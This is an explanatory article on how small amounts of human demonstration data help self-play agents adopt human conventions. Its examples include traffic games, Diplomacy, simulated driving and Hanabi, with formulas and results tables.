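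Suppose two drivers meet at three junctions, and changing sides between junctions is so awkward that the best response is to stay on whichever side the other driver uses at two or more of them. If the starting policy keeps right at all three, demonstrating keeping left at one junction isn't enough to switch it to the keep-left equilibrium, but demonstrating it at two is. If the policy already keeps left at one junction, a single demonstration at either of the others is enough.

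The condition fails if the best response to a partly changed partner is different from the best response to either the original or the fully changed one. For example, a driver who keeps left at one junction and right at the next may be so unpredictable that the best response is to stop. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because a learner can't overwrite a network's policy only in chosen states, so the practical algorithm uses an imitation term during training instead.

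### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the algorithm by training an agent with a few demonstrations and then placing it in a group that had trained separately. In their traffic game, ten agents earn 1 for each destination they reach and lose 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty demonstrated actions, two from each agent, were enough for the new agent to drive on the same side as the other nine. An agent trained by behavioral cloning on the same data drove poorly.

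In the communication game, cloning needed more data to learn how to move than to learn what the symbols meant. A speaker only has to map three landmarks to three symbols, and cloning learned this well. A listener also has to move to the right landmark from wherever it is, and cloning failed badly with fewer than about a thousand examples. With self-play, far fewer were enough, because the listener could practise moving and needed the examples only to learn what the symbols meant.

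The third test was a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. Collecting a plant earns 1, and catching the stag earns both players 5 if they reach it at the same moment. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, since an untrained partner rarely turns up and going after the stag alone earns nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore had to alter the rewards to train 40 hunting partners. With a moderate number of demonstrations from these partners, the algorithm often learned to hunt under the original rewards. It then reached an equilibrium that was better for both players, and earned more than two agents that had trained together without demonstrations.

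### Actions recorded without their states

A learner may have plenty of examples of what people do but little information about the situations in which they did it. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, call these unpaired data. Their method adds a third term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda_0L_{\text{paired}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{unpaired}}.$$

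The paired term is ordinary imitation. The unpaired term uses a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation, and pushes the learner to use each action about as often as the group does.

In the communication game, a long list of the speaker's symbols, without the goals they refer to, shows which three symbols it uses. That cuts the 6,840 possible languages to six, the number of ways to match three known symbols to three landmarks. If each landmark is the goal equally often, more unpaired data can't reduce the number. One example that pairs a symbol with its landmark leaves two languages, and a second example with a different landmark leaves one.

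Tucker and colleagues give the general count. With $S$ equally likely states and $A$ actions, there are $A^S$ deterministic policies. If action $j$ is the right one in $n_j$ of the states, the number of policies with the same action frequencies is

$$\frac{S!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_A!}.$$

With 12 states and three actions, the method reduces the number of possible policies from 531,441 to 34,650 if the group uses the actions equally often, and to 132 if it uses one action in ten states and each of the others in one. It therefore helps most when the group uses some actions much more often than others.

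The experiments fit this account. In a game where a speaker directs a listener to a target, Tucker and colleagues gave the learner 4,096 unpaired messages and up to six paired examples. With zero or one paired example, the unpaired messages didn't help, because the learner couldn't tell which message belonged to which situation. With two, three or four, the learner did significantly better than observationally augmented self-play. Across three tasks, for at least one number of paired examples, the method matched learners that had twice as many. The partners in all three tasks were other neural networks, not people.

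Too little unpaired data can do harm. If the data contain only one action, the discriminator pushes the learner to use that action everywhere. Tucker and colleagues note that this is easy to spot, because the learner fools the discriminator while its self-play results get worse.

### Staying close to a human policy

The methods above use demonstrations only in the states where they occurred. Another option is to clone a policy from the data first, and then penalise the learner for departing from it in any state. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, do this in an algorithm called piKL. They call the cloned policy the anchor. If $\tau_i$ is player $i$'s anchor and $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, the player maximises

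$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. For fixed opponents, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tau_i(a')\,e^{u_i(a')/\lambda}}.$$

The player starts from the human probabilities (the anchor) and shifts them towards actions with higher rewards. If the anchor is uniform, this is the logit formula with temperature $\lambda$, and the solution is a quantal response equilibrium.

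Suppose a cloned driver keeps left 90% of the time. The table shows what happens in the driving game when both drivers use this clone as their anchor.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Equilibrium probabilities of keeping left | Drivers match under the left convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004, 0.36, above 0.9999 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.957 | 92% |
| No limit (clone only) | 0.9 | 82% |

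A large penalty weight leaves the clone's mistakes in place. A small weight lets the rewards correct them, but below about 0.18 driving on the right is an equilibrium again, and the penalty alone no longer determines which side the drivers use. At intermediate weights, the penalty determines the convention and the rewards correct most of the mistakes.

Jacob and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. A player could always copy the anchor and incur no penalty, so the penalty for departing from it can't exceed the extra reward from doing so. If rewards range over an interval of length $D$, the divergence from the anchor is therefore at most $D/\lambda$ once the algorithm has converged. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting policies are also an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to $\lambda$. They prove no comparable bound for games with several incompatible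 equilibria.

### Diplomacy

The largest tests of this idea use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Everyone reveals their orders at once, and an attack often needs support from another player's unit. In the no-press version players can't talk, so allies have to arrive at the same plan by guessing. The studies below score most games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equally skilled players would average 14.3%.

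Imitation alone produces a reasonable but weak player. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to imitate human play in 46,148 online games. This policy scored 20.2% against six copies of an earlier imitation agent. They then added a search that computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, assuming that all players will follow the imitation policy afterwards. The resulting agent, SearchBot, averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 players on the website.

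Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
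| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The first row alone could mean that DORA is weaker than SearchBot, but then SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs. The last two rows are stronger evidence of incompatible equilibria, because the two runs differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

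Jacob and colleagues tested whether an agent with an anchor could play well while still playing like humans. In 226 games held out from training, they measured how often each agent's most likely order matched the human's. They also measured each agent's score against six imitation agents. With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL with $\lambda=0.001$ had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 7.9% for the clone. A search agent without an anchor averaged 31.3%, though it also used a different algorithm to find equilibria.

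The agent without an anchor probably did almost as well because human conventions were already built into it. It considered only actions to which the clone assigned high probability, and it evaluated positions with a network trained on human games.

The anchor matters more when an agent also relearns its values through self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two such agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. When planning, they draw each player's $\lambda$ at random from a range, so some simulated players stay close to human play and others pursue reward more freely. The agent itself plays with a low $\lambda$. It therefore expects human-like behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

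In a pool of other programs, these two agents scored 29% and 28%. An agent that started from networks trained on human games but had no anchor during self-play scored 15%. Its play became less human as training went on, so starting from human data was not enough to keep it near human conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem relies only on starting points, but Diplomacy has seven players, and nothing suggests that it meets the theorem's conditions.

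The final test was a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The ranking covers the 43 people and agents who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout training | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
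| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout training | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat six clones | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and each agent played 50 games. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so the tournament is good evidence that human data helped. It doesn't settle whether an anchor is better than training a best response to clones, since the gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is less than one standard error. No pure imitation agent took part. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

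### Half an hour of human driving

The amount of human data an anchor needs seems to vary greatly between tasks. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cloned anchors from between ten minutes and 30 hours of real driving. They then trained simulated drivers through about 60 years' worth of self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and they added a penalty for departing from the anchor.

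They then placed each driver in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes where every other road user followed their original path. The imitation method in the last row used the whole dataset.

| Human driving used | Method | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
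| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data was enough to cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. Ten minutes also reduced at-fault collisions but increased total collisions. All the anchored drivers left the road more often than the driver trained without human data.

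It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from adopting human conventions, because slower driving would prevent some collisions under any convention. Drivers without an anchor mostly went too fast. They finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for anchored drivers, and were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded human but 2.4 metres to one side. An anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The recorded road users also couldn't react, so the test measures whether a driver fits into existing traffic but not whether people would respond well to it.

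*SPACeR* (2025) had already combined self-play with a human reference policy, using a KL penalty and a reward for actions that are likely under the reference policy. Cornelisse and colleagues report that this reference was a large model trained on all 500,000 scenes in the dataset, but their own results suggest that much less data may be enough.

### When a few thousand games are too few

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other limited hints. Experienced players share elaborate conventions about what a hint means. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents learn these conventions from a small dataset of 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The agents' partners were programs that imitate people, built from a private set of more than 100,000 games.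 The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Small dataset | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Self-play with anchor | Small dataset | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Cloning | Small dataset | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.6 | 18.8 |

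An anchor improved on both self-play and cloning, but in the two-player game it did far worse than off-belief learning, a method designed for working with unfamiliar partners that uses no human data. So agents don't always need demonstrations to find a strategy that suits people, but they do in the driving game, because the two sides are equally good. Other-play, another method that Dizdarević and colleagues tested, prevents agents from arbitrarily favoring one of several equivalent strategies, so each driver would choose a side at random.

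The last row suggests that the small dataset was the main problem for the best-response method. That row is also a favourable test, because the agent and its partners learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet tested the agents with people.

A simple clone gets more right in driving than in Hanabi. A driver who briefly leaves a human path can often recover, and the map shows where the lanes are. In Hanabi, one misread hint can lead to a wrong play, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. The meaning of a hint also depends on the game so far, so a few thousand games cover only a small part of the hints players might need to understand.

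A small dataset of demonstrations is enough to choose an equilibrium only if it includes situations where the candidate equilibria prescribe different actions. More data from other situations doesn't help. For example, hours of footage of one-way streets don't show which side drivers take when they meet an oncoming car.

### An unreliable anchor and unfamiliar partners

A biased anchor can remove the true convention. Suppose everyone keeps left, but the footage comes from a road where roadworks often blocked the left lane, so the cloned driver keeps left only 40% of the time. If the penalty's weight is above about 0.34, keeping left is no longer an equilibrium of the penalised game. At a weight of 0.4, both drivers keep right 93% of the time. At weights below about 0.34, both conventions remain equilibria, but the anchor favours keeping right. An anchor cloned from an even mix of footage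 from left-driving and right-driving countries favours neither convention.

An anchor also reflects the particular people whose data it was trained on. Gray and colleagues trained their Diplomacy policy only on players with above-average ratings, while Cornelisse and colleagues used only the paths of the cars that collected the data. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how sensitive their results are to the anchor. Their trained drivers did much better than the anchors, so self-play corrected at least some of the anchors' mistakes, but this doesn't show that it would correct a wrong convention. Drivers who all follow the same wrong convention don't collide with one another in self-play, so their rewards don't reflect the error.

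Even a correct anchor matches only the convention of the group that gave the demonstrations. In a country that drives on the right, the cloned driver who keeps left 90% of the time would match the other drivers in one encounter out of ten. The version trained with a weight of 0.25 would match them in one out of 500, because training removed nearly all the cases where the clone mistakenly kept right.

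A learner can guard against this by continuing to update its beliefs after training. The human-like partners in the Hanabi test use the history of each game, so they can respond to a partner who plays unexpectedly. Peters and colleagues' robot goes further and compares several equilibria at every step, which requires solving the game repeatedly.

Adapting is safest when only one side does it. If one driver keeps left, an oncoming driver keeps right, and both switch at the same moment, their choices still conflict. Peters and colleagues assume that people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot should follow it. Two such robots meeting on an empty road would have no one to follow, because each is designed to adapt to people.
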